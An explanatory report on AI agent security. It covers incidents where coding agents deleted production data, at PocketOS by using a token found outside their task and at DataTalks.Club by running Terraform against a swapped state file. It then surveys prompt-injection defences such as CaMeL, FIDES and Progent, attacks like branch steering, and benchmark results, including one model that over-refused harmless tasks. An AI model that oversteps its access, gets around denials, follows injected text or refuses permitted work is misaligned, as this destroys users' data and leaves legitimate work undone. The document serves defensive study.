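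2. It chose to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway.
3. It had no token for this, but found one elsewhere in the company's data. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains.
4. Railway accepted the token and deleted the volume, which also held live data. The whole incident took nine seconds.

The newest backup PocketOS could find was three months old. Its staff began reconstructing the missing bookings from emails, calendars and payment records. Railway then recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

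Crane and Railway largely agree about the token. Crane said that nothing had warned PocketOS that a token for managing domains could also delete live data. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the token covered everything in the customer's account. He adds that narrower tokens existed, but that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required.

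Railway's website already gave users 48 hours to undo a volume deletion, but its API, which the agent used, deleted volumes immediately. The API served mainly scripts, whose actions a programmer had chosen in advance, so a confirmation step would have seemed unnecessary. An agent uses the same API but chooses its actions as it goes. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the API.

### Functions and permissions the agents did not need

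Excessive functionality, OWASP's first cause, is hard to remove from a coding agent because it has to run commands. Railway offers a connector with a fixed set of tools as an alternative, and Abdelwahab writes that an agent using it cannot go rogue. That is true only if the agent has no other way to reach Railway. An agent that can send web requests and finds a token can bypass the connector, much as the one at PocketOS bypassed Railway's safer interfaces.

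Replit's planning mode temporarily removes functionality from the agent. An agent with no tool for changing the database cannot violate a freeze, however it interprets the instruction. But the user cannot do any development while the mode is on, which may be why SaaStr does not consider it a complete solution.

Excessive permissions explain more of the damage:

| Incident | What the agent could do | What its task required |
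|---|---|---|
| Replit | Change and delete live data | Change a test database |
| AWS | Whatever the misconfigured role allowed | Less than that, according to Amazon |
| PocketOS | Anything in the company's Railway account, once it had found the token | Work on the test system |

Least privilege would have prevented the deletions at Replit and PocketOS while still letting the agents do their work. It would probably have prevented the AWS interruption too, if Kiro's task did not require deleting the environment. These incidents fit CWE-250 well.

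Choosing a narrower token may not have been as simple as Abdelwahab suggests. He describes tokens for an account, a workspace or a single project, and a project token can be limited further to one environment, such as staging. As he describes them, these levels restrict where a token works but not what it can do there. A token created to change the live site's domains might still have been able to delete that site's data. Railway's fourth option, meant for outside applications, does let users grant individual permissions.

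### When the task includes deleting things

In February 2026 an agent deleted the systems behind DataTalks.Club, an online course platform, while doing a task that required delete permissions. The platform's owner, alexeyondata, describes the incident in detail and accepts the blame in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*.

He managed the platform with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and keeps a record of what it manages. To save $5 to $10 a month, he put a new website under the same Terraform setup, although the agent, Claude Code, had advised keeping the two separate. He had also changed computers and left Terraform's record on the old one, so when the agent ran Terraform, it found no record of the existing infrastructure and began to create everything again.

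The owner noticed, stopped the process and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old record to the new computer so that the agent could compare it with the current one. The agent replaced the current record with the old one, and he did not notice. It then proposed using Terraform to delete the duplicates, because Terraform had created them. But the record now described the live platform, so Terraform deleted the platform instead, including its database and automatic backups. The database held two and a half years of students' homework and projects.

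AWS found a copy that the owner could not see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table alone had 1,943,200 rows.

The agent could not have done its task without permission to delete. Permission to delete only the duplicates would have been safe, but somebody would have had to identify them first, and the owner had given that job to the agent. Separate cloud accounts for the website and the course platform would have been more practical, because the boundary would have existed before anyone made a mistake. The owner was later considering separate accounts for development and live use.

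Some risk also remains in Replit's new design. The agent never touches the live database directly, but it may change the structure of the development database, for instance by removing a column. Replit applies that change to the live database when the user publishes the application. It flags changes that could remove data, lets the user test them on a copy and waits for approval. But if the agent has renamed a column and the user doesn't confirm that it is a rename, the data in the live column is lost.

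### Older counterparts of excessive autonomy

MITRE lists "excessive agency" under CWE-250, which leaves out autonomy, although MITRE's revised entry on missing user interaction now covers part of it. Long before agents existed, engineers had several ways to restrain a program or person with too much freedom to act.

One is separation of privilege, a term with two meanings. Saltzer and Schroeder meant a lock that needs two keys. In CWE-250, MITRE uses it to mean isolating code that needs special privileges from all other code. Under the second meaning, a small, ordinary program would hold the permission to delete volumes, and an agent could only send it requests. Railway's own agent fits both meanings, because Railway holds back the agent's destructive operations until the user has reviewed them.

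Two-person approval, the peer review that Amazon made mandatory, is the closest counterpart. It has long protected live systems from engineers who are careless, mistaken or dishonest. The permissions at AWS did not provide this protection, because Kiro acted with the engineer's authority and the two together counted as only one approver. Requiring the engineer to confirm Kiro's actions would have added a check, but a second engineer who had not been working on the problem would have been a more independent one.

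Reversible operations let users undo a harmful action that nobody caught beforehand. If Railway's 48-hour delay had applied to every route, PocketOS could have undone the deletion as soon as it noticed. Replit's *Data recovery* describes restoring a live database to an earlier point in time, with seven days of history on one of Replit's plans.

A destructive action can be reversed only if the agent cannot also destroy the means of recovery. Deleting the database at DataTalks.Club also deleted its automatic backups, and when the volume at PocketOS was deleted, the customer could no longer see its backups. The owner of DataTalks.Club now keeps backups that Terraform does not manage, and an automated process restores one every night and checks that the restored database can be queried. Railway now delays the deletion of backups as well.

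Restoring deleted data does not undo the effects of its absence, such as the hours in which a rental company cannot find its bookings. No one can reverse the disclosure of a salary, or a payment once a fraudster has withdrawn the money. For those actions, a developer still has to rely on limits or approval beforehand.

### What people notice when they approve

Either the agent's tool or the system it acts on can require the human approval that OWASP recommends, but it is safer for the system to require it. At PocketOS, a confirmation at Railway would have covered every route, including a web request sent straight to Railway, which a confirmation in Cursor might not have covered.

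Asking users for permission more often does not necessarily help. Suppose an agent asks 100 times in a week and one request is harmful. A user who approves everything without reading is right 99 times, and so learns that reading is a waste of time. Invariant Labs' observation that many users choose "Always Allow" is consistent with this.

The DataTalks.Club incident suggests that the content of the request matters too. The owner was watching both times the agent went wrong. The first time, he saw Terraform's long list of resources to create, realized that most of them already existed and stopped the process. The second time, he read the agent's explanation that deleting through Terraform would be cleaner and simpler, found it logical and let the agent continue. The command also skipped Terraform's confirmation prompt.

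He caught the first mistake from a list that ordinary code produced, but missed a much worse one that the agent described in its own words. The agent's explanation was true of Terraform in general, but it left out which record Terraform was using. A list of what Terraform was about to delete would have included the course database. This is only one person's experience, but it gives developers a reason to have ordinary code write the approval request from the action itself.

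The owner no longer lets agents run Terraform commands. He reviews each plan and carries out deletions himself. He also turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS, which someone has to turn off before deleting anything. An agent with enough permissions could turn it off too, so it mainly protects against accidents.

### Programs that look for another route

Hardy's compiler was passive. If the operating system had refused to let it write to a file, the compiler would have reported an error. Engineers who apply least privilege to such a program can list the permissions they have given it and be fairly sure it will use no others.

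The agent at PocketOS hit an obstacle, looked for a way around it and found a token that nobody had given it for the task. At DataTalks.Club, the agent switched to Terraform after reporting that it could not complete the deletion with its first method.

An agent like this has the permissions of every credential it can find, including those the developer never meant it to have. Miller and colleagues had warned of a program that tries all its keys until one works, but that program had only the keys someone had given it. The established principle still applies, but a developer has to search more widely to apply it, because files, settings and old scripts may all contain passwords or tokens, and an unused token can stay valid for years. Removing such secrets from the agent's server worked well in Goel's experiment. Railway's connector avoids the problem by using short-lived tokens that it does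 not store on the user's computer.

An agent may also treat a refusal as a problem to solve, whereas a passive program stops when its request is denied. Blocking one route therefore protects the data only if every other route has the same restriction. Railway had a 48-hour delay on its website but none on its programming interface, and the agent used the interface. Removing credentials would not have helped at DataTalks.Club, where the agent was allowed to use both routes and the second one led to the wrong database.

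## CaMeL: a capability-based design for agents

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) is a design in which an agent plans its steps before it reads anything untrusted. An ordinary agent chooses each step after reading the previous result, so a stranger's text can influence every later step. Debenedetti and colleagues described CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind. The design leaves the models unchanged and puts the protection in the software around them. As in a parameterized query, outside text can supply values but cannot add commands.

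### Willison's dual-LLM pattern

CaMeL builds on *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, April 2023), which proposed dividing an assistant between two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools. A quarantined model reads emails, web pages and other untrusted text, but has no tools. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes work between them.

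Suppose the user asks for a summary of an email. The privileged model directs the controller to fetch the email, and the controller stores the text under a name such as `$VAR1` and returns only that name. The privileged model then requests a summary of `$VAR1`. The quarantined model writes the summary, and the controller stores it as `$VAR2` and displays it to the user. The privileged model never sees the text of the email or the summary. Willison allowed it to see the quarantined model's output only when the controller can verify that output, such as a choice from a fixed set of categories.

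Willison himself called the solution "pretty bad", because it is complicated to build and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model would undo it. Debenedetti and colleagues found a further weakness, which Willison (2025) explains with an example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested in their last meeting. The quarantined model must extract Bob's address and the document's name from the meeting notes. If someone has tampered with the notes, it may return a stranger's address. The assistant then performs the steps the user wanted but sends the document to the wrong person.

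### One request through CaMeL

In CaMeL, the privileged model writes a complete program from the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools. It uses a restricted version of Python, a programming language that most models know well. For the request about Bob, the program might look like this:

```
notes = find_notes("last meeting")
address = ask_quarantined("Find Bob's email address", notes, EmailAddress)
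title = ask_quarantined("Find the document Bob asked for", notes, Text)
document = fetch_document(title)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program and makes the tool calls. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes two labels that the interpreter attaches to values. "Sources" records where a value came from, and "Readers" records who may read it. The interpreter also tracks which values it derived from which others. Before each tool call, it runs a policy, a short function that examines the call, its arguments and their labels, and allows or refuses the call.

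Suppose the user is Ana. Ana, Bob and Carla can all read the notes, but only Ana and Bob can read the document.

| Step | What the interpreter records | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Find the notes | Source: the notes file. Readers: Ana, Bob, Carla | The policy always allows reading notes |
| Extract the address | Derived from the notes by the quarantined model | The answer must have the form of an email address |
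| Extract the title | Derived from the notes by the quarantined model | The answer must be text |
| Fetch the document | Source: the document store, using a title from the notes. Readers: Ana, Bob | The policy always allows Ana's agent to fetch her documents |
| Send the email | The recipient depends on the notes, the attachment on the document store and the notes | Does Ana trust this address, and may its owner read the document? |

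If Ana's policy lists Bob's address as trusted, the interpreter sends the email without asking her. If the notes caused the quarantined model to return a stranger's address, both checks in the last row fail, and the interpreter can refuse the call or ask Ana.

An instruction in the notes to delete Ana's files would have no effect, because the quarantined model cannot call tools and the program contains no step that deletes anything. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) call this property control-flow integrity, meaning that the agent's tool calls stay within a program determined by the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted data may determine which existing branch runs, but it cannot add a new one.

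Control-flow integrity alone would have stopped the 2025 GitHub demonstration, because a program written from the owner's request to look at public issues would not have needed to open private repositories. Control-flow integrity would not have stopped EchoLeak, which sent data out in the URL of an image in Copilot's answer and so needed no additional tool call. CaMeL's labels could have prevented that leak, but only if the interpreter had treated loading the image as sending data and checked who would receive it.

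### Two meanings of "capability"

CaMeL's labels don't grant access as a classical capability does, such as the one Hardy wanted his compiler to receive for each file. The interpreter calls tools with Ana's permissions regardless of the values' labels, and the policy uses those labels to determine when to refuse a call. The Readers label therefore resembles an access list more than a classical capability.

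| Property | Classical capability | CaMeL's label |
|---|---|---|
| Grants access | Yes, to the object it refers to | No, a policy decides |
| Protected from forgery | Yes, the operating system keeps it | Yes, the interpreter keeps it outside the prompt |
| Limits what a program can pass on | The holder can pass on a weaker version | The labels of the original values still count when the program combines or rewrites them |
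| Separates the user's authority from an outsider's | Yes, each party supplies its own capabilities | Only if the policy takes the value's source into account |

CaMeL also applies complete mediation, since the interpreter checks every tool call. It partly repairs the confused-deputy fault (CWE-441) because the Sources label preserves the origin of each value. Someone still has to write a policy that uses the label. Narisetty and colleagues classify CaMeL as a form of classical integrity protection, which describes these labels better than "capability" does.

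*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026), a later design, is closer to Hardy's remedy. It replaces confidential data with unpredictable reference IDs before the data reaches the model. An agent that has to forward an invoice receives an ID and a short summary, such as the supplier, the amount and the due date. The ID works only for a certain user and session, for a limited time and for permitted destinations. The model can pass the ID to a tool but cannot use it to read the invoice. The ID alone does not let the model send anything either. A separate program must approve the exact request, and changing the recipient afterwards invalidates the approval.

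### FIDES and information-flow control

Microsoft's FIDES also uses two models, but its privileged model chooses one step at a time instead of writing the whole program in advance. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each value an integrity label, which is either trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which lists who may read it. When the agent combines two values, the result is trusted only if both values were. The people who may read it are those who could already read both:

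readers(x combined with y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

If Ana, Bob and Carla may read the notes, and Bob, Carla and Dev may read the budget, only Bob and Carla may read a summary of both.

FIDES enforces two basic policies:

- The agent may take a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the decision to call the tool and all the tool's arguments are trusted.
- The agent may send data to a group of recipients only if recipients ⊆ readers(data).

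Developers can relax the policy on consequential actions for particular arguments. For a chat message, they might require a trusted recipient but allow text the agent took from a web page. The policy on recipients does not stop prompt injection, as Costa and colleagues point out, but it limits the damage, because even a hijacked agent cannot send the data to anyone who isn't permitted to read it.

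The privileged model in FIDES can read trusted results directly. FIDES hides a result in a variable only if reading it would make the model's context less trusted or more confidential. (In their experiments, Costa and colleagues hid data only to protect integrity.) The model may open a variable, but FIDES then treats the model's decisions as untrusted and blocks consequential actions.

The privileged model can learn a little about the variable's contents without reading them by asking the quarantined model a question with a restricted answer. For example, a user might ask the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if there is one. The quarantined model answers only yes or no. If the answer is yes, it extracts the date and participants into another variable, which the privileged model passes to the calendar without reading. A developer can reasonably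 let the privileged model act on the yes or no, because a single bit can't contain an instruction. However, a false email could still cause the agent to add a false meeting to the calendar.

### AgentDojo and the tasks that each design completes

Researchers usually test such designs on the *AgentDojo* (2024) benchmark, which contains 97 realistic tasks and 629 security tests. The tasks take place in a simulated office workspace, travel service, bank and Slack (a workplace chat program). In a security test, the agent works on a user's task while reading data that contains an attacker's instructions. The benchmark measures how many tasks the agent completes and how often the attacker succeeds.

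Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo. Some of them had also built the benchmark, so runs by other researchers are a useful check. Those runs support the claim for stopping attacks but not for completing tasks. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL without any attacks, using Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5, and it completed 49 of the 97 tasks. In 22 others the program ran but did not do what the user wanted, and in at least 17 it violated a policy. They did not test the model without CaMeL, so these figures do not show how many of the failures were due to CaMeL's design.

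The table breaks this result down by environment and adds Costa and colleagues' results for FIDES, also without attacks. The models and policies differ, so the table does not show which design is better.

| Environment | Tasks whose steps depend on what the agent reads | CaMeL, Claude Haiku 4.5 | FIDES, GPT-4o | No defense, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 2 of 40 | 70% | 59.0% | 75.0% |
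| Travel | 2 of 20 | 45% | 41.0% | 70.0% |
| Banking | 7 of 16 | 38% | 52.5% | 98.8% |
| Slack | 9 of 21 | 29% | 47.6% | 93.3% |

FIDES lost about 46 percentage points in both banking and Slack, but 16 in workspace. CaMeL also did worst in banking and Slack, where the right steps most often depend on something the agent has to read first. Travel has few tasks of that kind, and Costa and colleagues attribute the losses there to GPT-4o's trouble with variables. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

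Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks without a defense. With FIDES's policies on, AgentDojo still reported three, but the researchers inspected them and judged that none had really succeeded.

Peters-Gill and colleagues, who include one of CaMeL's designers, tested newer models. They divided each AgentDojo environment among several specialized agents, with an orchestrator agent assigning the work. They wrote no policies, so the results depend only on the fixed program. The table shows how often attacks succeeded in 949 tests per model and setting.

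| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | CaMeL extended across agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 resisted almost all of the benchmark's attacks even without CaMeL. But those attacks are fixed in advance, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's result does not show it could resist an attacker who adapts. Most attackers who persisted against Claude Opus 4.5, for example, succeeded. The best reason to use CaMeL with a strong model is therefore that its guarantee does not weaken as the attacker keeps trying.

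The stronger models also lost less performance with CaMeL. On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, CaMeL reduced the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the same five models, but by 13.4 points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. One AgentDojo result is hard to interpret because Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks even without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues suspect that the model associated the benchmark with attacks.

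The privileged model has to write code that handles a tool's output before anyone has seen it, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add the output format to every tool's description.

CaMeL also needs calls to a second, quarantined model, though Willison notes that this model can be smaller and cheaper. It might run on the user's computer, in which case the company that provides the privileged model would never see the user's emails or files.

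### Agents that instruct other agents

When each agent ran CaMeL, all the attacks that still succeeded had crossed from one agent to another. An agent that had handled untrusted text included some of it in a request to a second agent. The second agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, and its privileged model read the text as an instruction. Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove that if a system has at least two agents and one tool that returns untrusted data, and the agents can freely use results in their requests to each other, some user request will let that data influence another agent's program.

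Their repair divides each request into an instruction and a set of variables. The receiving agent's privileged model is given only the instruction, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Untrusted text must be passed in the variables, which keep their labels. This is again the structure of a parameterized query. The repair lowered scores on AssetOpsBench by another 3.2 percentage points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

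### When the untrusted text contains the plan

CaMeL's program can contain conditions, so its plan can depend in part on what the tools return. For example, CaMeL could handle the three emails and the possible meeting by writing a step that creates an event if the quarantined model answers yes. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) therefore slightly overstate the restriction in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* when they write that the plan cannot depend on what the tools return. However, the privileged model cannot write steps for unforeseen cases.

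Suppose Ana asks her agent to do everything on a to-do list that a colleague has emailed her. The list might include a payment, a hotel booking or a change to a file, but the privileged model has to write the program before the list is read. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks likewise require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Costa and colleagues report that FIDES failed most of these tasks by design. The user has asked the agent to obey a file, which is also what an attacker wants it to do, and a person has to decide whether the instructions are good ones because no label can show that.

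An agent that operates a computer through its screen faces the same difficulty at almost every step, because it has to see a window before it knows where to click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model write programs in advance with branches for many possible situations, such as a cookie notice that may or may not appear. These programs contained about 40 branches on average, compared with fewer than four for AgentDojo tasks, and about half of their steps were alternatives that did not run. The agent kept up to 57% of the performance of the best unprotected models. That is a large loss, but the result shows that a fixed program can handle more uncertainty than the AgentDojo tasks require.

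*AgentDyn* (2026) criticizes AgentDojo and similar benchmarks for having too few tasks in which an agent must revise its plan. These benchmarks also rarely include helpful instructions from third parties, such as a notice on a checkout page that the customer must log in first. If such tasks are common in real work, AgentDojo underestimates how much a fixed program limits an agent.

### False answers and the branches they choose

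CaMeL does not guarantee that the quarantined model's answers are true. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal analysis, finds that an injection cannot add a tool call to a dual-LLM agent with a fixed plan, but it can make an answer that the plan uses wrong. In Ana's case, altered notes could lead the quarantined model to return the name of the wrong document. If Bob may read that document too, every check succeeds and he receives it. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that causes an empty summary. These attacks need no forbidden call, and neither did the job posting in Pedro and colleagues' experiment that made the chatbot deny there were any jobs.

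False answers can do more harm when the program uses them to choose a branch. In an attack that Foerster and colleagues call "branch steering", misleading content on a web page can cause the quarantined model to misreport what is on the screen, and the agent then follows a branch that the privileged model wrote for a different situation. Policies help little because a click has no fixed meaning that a policy could check. The researchers tried comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and asking a second model to confirm the answer, but they expect any defense against this attack to be probabilistic.

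The choice of branch can also reveal private information. Suppose a program sends one of two harmless messages, depending on the quarantined model's answer. If an injection makes that answer depend on a private note, anyone who sees which message arrived learns something about the note, even though neither message contains any of its text. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* shows that labels miss this leak if they track only the data and not the choice of branch. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, describe a similar leak in which a secret number determines how many times a program repeats a visible step. They suggest limiting the repetitions or combining them into a single call.

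In FIDES, Costa and colleagues accept that an agent's choice of steps can leak information. Preventing such leaks entirely would stop the agent from calling almost any tool with publicly visible effects after it reads something confidential. Accepting them is a reasonable compromise for most office work, where leaking one bit rarely matters, but it is less reasonable if an attacker can repeat the attack many times.

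Text that the agent displays also needs its own protection. Tallam and Miller point out that a summary can repeat a hostile instruction, which a human reader may then follow. The page that shows the summary is also a sink, so it still has to encode or sanitize the text and restrict links and images. Willison's 2023 proposal also restricted links and images.

### Policies for every tool

Someone has to write CaMeL's policies. Nikolaou and colleagues quote one that allows the agent to change a password only if the new password came from the user. This policy is easy to write and would rarely block an honest request. A policy for payments is harder to write. Requiring the account number to come from the user would block payment of a fraudster's invoice, but it would also block payment of every genuine invoice, because the supplier provides that number. A policy that accepts known suppliers would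 allow most payments, as long as someone keeps the list up to date.

Debenedetti and colleagues list the work of writing and maintaining policies as a limitation of their design. Willison is "deeply nervous" about any system that requires users to think about security policies, which he still finds difficult after two decades in application security. Tallam and Miller expect large organizations with hundreds of tools to end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules. They propose shared modules and a common policy language, which might help a company with security staff but not a person configuring an assistant at home.

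The policies also check only one call at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues wanted rules about the whole task, such as requiring approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network, or that every incident ticket it opens is eventually resolved or passed on. Their extension, CaMeLoT, checks the program against such rules before it runs. If the program could break a rule, CaMeLoT sends the privileged model a description of how, so that the model can correct the program. CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe programs they wrote, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. They had chosen rules that CaMeL's policies cannot easily express, so the result shows what the extension adds but doesn't measure how often CaMeL fails.

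Another of their tests had no attacker. A user in a hurry told the agent to skip the approval and disconnect the computer, and the model wrote a program that did so. CaMeL allowed it because it trusts the user's request and the program written from it. For the same reason, CaMeL's separation of the two models would probably have done little to prevent the deletion at DataTalks.Club. Trusting the request is also risky if the user has pasted in a stranger's text, as Willison noted in 2023. Tallam and Miller suggest screening requests for suspicious phrases, but an attacker can reword a request to avoid such a filter.

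### How often the agent has to ask

When a policy refuses a call, the agent can ask the user to approve it. This may happen even with Ana's harmless request. If Bob asked for the document because he has no access to it, he is not on its list of readers, so the interpreter has to ask Ana before sending it.

Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that users may tire of such questions and approve everything. Kolluri and colleagues, also at Microsoft, argue that labels should reduce this problem, because an agent with labels needs to ask only when a call breaks a policy, while many agents already ask before every consequential action. They ran several agents on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini and measured the number of confirmations in the tasks each agent completed, and the share of tasks it completed without asking.

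| Agent | Confirmations | Tasks completed without asking |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Labels and policies, without hidden variables | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | About 17 | 59.1% |

Prudentia is their own extension of FIDES, in which the privileged model knows the policies and tries to plan around them. In the comparison, an unprotected agent completes more tasks than FIDES, but it completes far fewer on its own if it has to ask before each consequential action. The experiment assumes that users approve every legitimate request and reject every attack, so it measures how many questions people would face but not how well they would answer them.

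Prudentia can also ask the user to approve a text instead of the actions that follow from it. If an email contains ten tasks, the user reads the email once and declares it trusted, and the agent then carries out all ten without asking again. Users are more likely to read one email carefully than to check ten confirmations carefully. But if the user overlooks an injected instruction among the tasks, the agent will treat that instruction as trusted too.

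## Checking authority at each tool call: an audit and four designs

CaMeL's interpreter checks every tool call before running it. An agent built with a common framework may have no such check unless the developer adds one. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, looked for this check in LangChain, its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe.

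He separates two decisions that developers easily confuse: which tools the model may call at all, and whether a particular call, with its particular values, is allowed for this user. A shop that gives its assistant a refund tool has not agreed to send any amount to any account. (The "capability gates" of the title control which tools are available. They are not capabilities in Hardy's sense.)

### What the frameworks check by default

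In June 2026 Mellafe Zuvic read fixed versions of the public code and followed each tool call from the model's output to its execution.

| Framework | What it checks by default | What it leaves to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain and LangGraph | The tool exists and, in common cases, the values have the right form | Whether the values are permitted |
| LlamaIndex | The tool exists | Whether the values are permitted |
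| Stripe Agent Toolkit | The action is on the developer's list and within the Stripe key's permissions | Whether this amount, customer or payment is permitted |

Checking a value's format doesn't help against an attacker, because a stranger's account number has the same format as the merchant's. LangChain and LlamaIndex can prompt a person to approve tool calls, but only if the developer sets this up.

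To show the consequence, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a tool call that changed a simulated merchant's payout account to an attacker's, and LangChain carried it out. He then put his own checker, ScopeGate, in front of the tool, and ScopeGate refused the same call because the account was not on the operator's list. He had written the call in advance, so the demonstration shows what happens once a model makes an unauthorized call, without measuring how often models do so. His companion benchmark, which he cites for that rate, found that 12 low-cost models attempted an unauthorized call in 60.3% of trials on average, and 15 flagship models in 18.9%.

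ScopeGate refused all 48 prepared attacks and 29 unauthorized attempts by a model that saw the reason for each refusal. In a separate test, it allowed all ten legitimate calls. Because of an ordinary bug, an earlier version accepted a payment whose amount was "not a number", a special value that never counts as greater than a limit.

The audit covers defaults in public code, not deployed applications, and Stripe's hosted service may make further checks. Mellafe Zuvic reports no vulnerability in the frameworks, which is fair because a library for building agents doesn't have to include rules about whose account a shop may pay. If a developer relies on the defaults for a tool that moves money, the application's flaw is CWE-862 (missing authorization), and the established fix is complete mediation.

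Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, reached a similar conclusion in August. They work for VotalAI, which sells a product that adds such checks. They ran LangGraph with a scripted agent, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the authorization rules of MCP. By default, none of the three frameworks limited what a hijacked agent could do with its tools. MCP's rules tie each token to one server, but they do not reduce an agent's authority when it delegates work to another agent. The two audits overlap only on LangGraph, so only their LangGraph findings directly confirm each other.

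Good rules also help only where people apply them. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey of 7,973 live MCP servers in which more than 40% offered their tools without authentication.

### Why the minimum depends on the task

A check on each call needs a rule to check against, and an agent's needs, unlike a fixed program's, change with each request.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes an agent that has to summarize the open issues in one GitHub repository, which takes two read-only tools. If the user signs in with a broad token of the older type, the agent gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, and can use them in every repository the user can open. A token limited to reading the one repository would suit this request but not the next, which is to repair a failing build.

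Shi, He and colleagues (2025) note in *Progent* that the same tool can be necessary for one request and dangerous for another. Surapani and colleagues add that least privilege has to be set at several levels: the tools the agent can see, the values in each call, the amount of data a tool returns, and the authority the agent passes to others. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accordingly defines least privilege for agents by the current task, with limits that change as the task does.

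One option is to hide a dangerous tool until the task calls for it. In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026) show an agent the tool for sending mail only after a trusted step has confirmed the recipient. They compared this with a filter that shows whichever tool is useful next. All seven models they tested made the attacker's call in 25% of trials with that filter and in no trials with their own method. The models still completed every task that required a dangerous tool.

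The figure was 25% for every model because the filter exposed the dangerous tool too early in a quarter of the tasks. The protection fails if untrusted text can forge the confirmation. It also ends once the tool is available, because the method does not check which recipient the model enters.

### Who sets the authority and who enforces it

Four recent designs use ordinary code to make the final check on each tool call: Progent (Shi and colleagues), IntentCap (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026, *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*), AgentCap (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026, *AGENTCAP*), and DelegateGuard, a monitor for delegated work (Tran-Truong and colleagues). They differ in where the rules come from.

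| Design | Who drafts the authority | What limits the draft | What happens at each call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | An LLM, from the user's request and later from tool results | Any increase needs approval | Code compares the call with the current policy |
| IntentCap | An LLM, for one action at a time | Code checks that each value comes from a permitted source | Code checks the grant and uses it up |
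| DelegateGuard | A trusted component, from a template; agents then draft grants for other agents | A new grant may not exceed the one above it | A monitor checks the action against the agent's grant |
| AgentCap | A person, who writes a policy for the application | Code issues a grant only if the request meets the policy | A gateway checks a signed token |

### Progent: policies that an LLM writes and updates

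A Progent policy is a list of rules that allow or forbid a tool call based on the tool's name and the values in the call. Code enforces the policy and blocks any call that no rule allows. An LLM writes the first policy from the user's request, before the agent reads anything from outside. After a tool returns something relevant, the LLM may propose a new policy.

Before the new policy takes effect, a solver, a program that decides whether logical statements can be true, compares it with the old one. If A(P) is the set of all calls that policy P allows, the new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if:

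A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Anything else counts as an expansion and needs approval, even if the new policy removes ten permissions and adds one. In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list in an email.

| What the LLM has just read | What it proposes | How the solver classifies it |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Search for that email | Starting policy |
| The to-do list | Read recent mail, look up the user's name on Slack and post a summary there | Expansion |
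| The user's Slack name | Post only to that name | Narrowing |
| A recent email with an injected instruction | Send mail to a stranger | Expansion |

Progent can carry out a request like this, which CaMeL cannot easily do, but someone has to approve the expansion of authority that the list requires and refuse the one that the attacker wants. The solver establishes only that the agent's authority would grow, and it can't distinguish the two expansions because both come from text in an email.

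Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the benchmark used for CaMeL, and on a similar benchmark, ASB. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, the share was 70.3% without Progent and 3.9% with it. They report that task completion stayed about the same.

In these tests the software approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The low attack rates therefore came from the policies the LLM wrote, not from the guarantee that authority cannot grow without approval. Without any updates, the starting policy reduced attack success on AgentDojo to 2.5%. When a security-conscious person reviewed the starting policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so a user would not have many to review.

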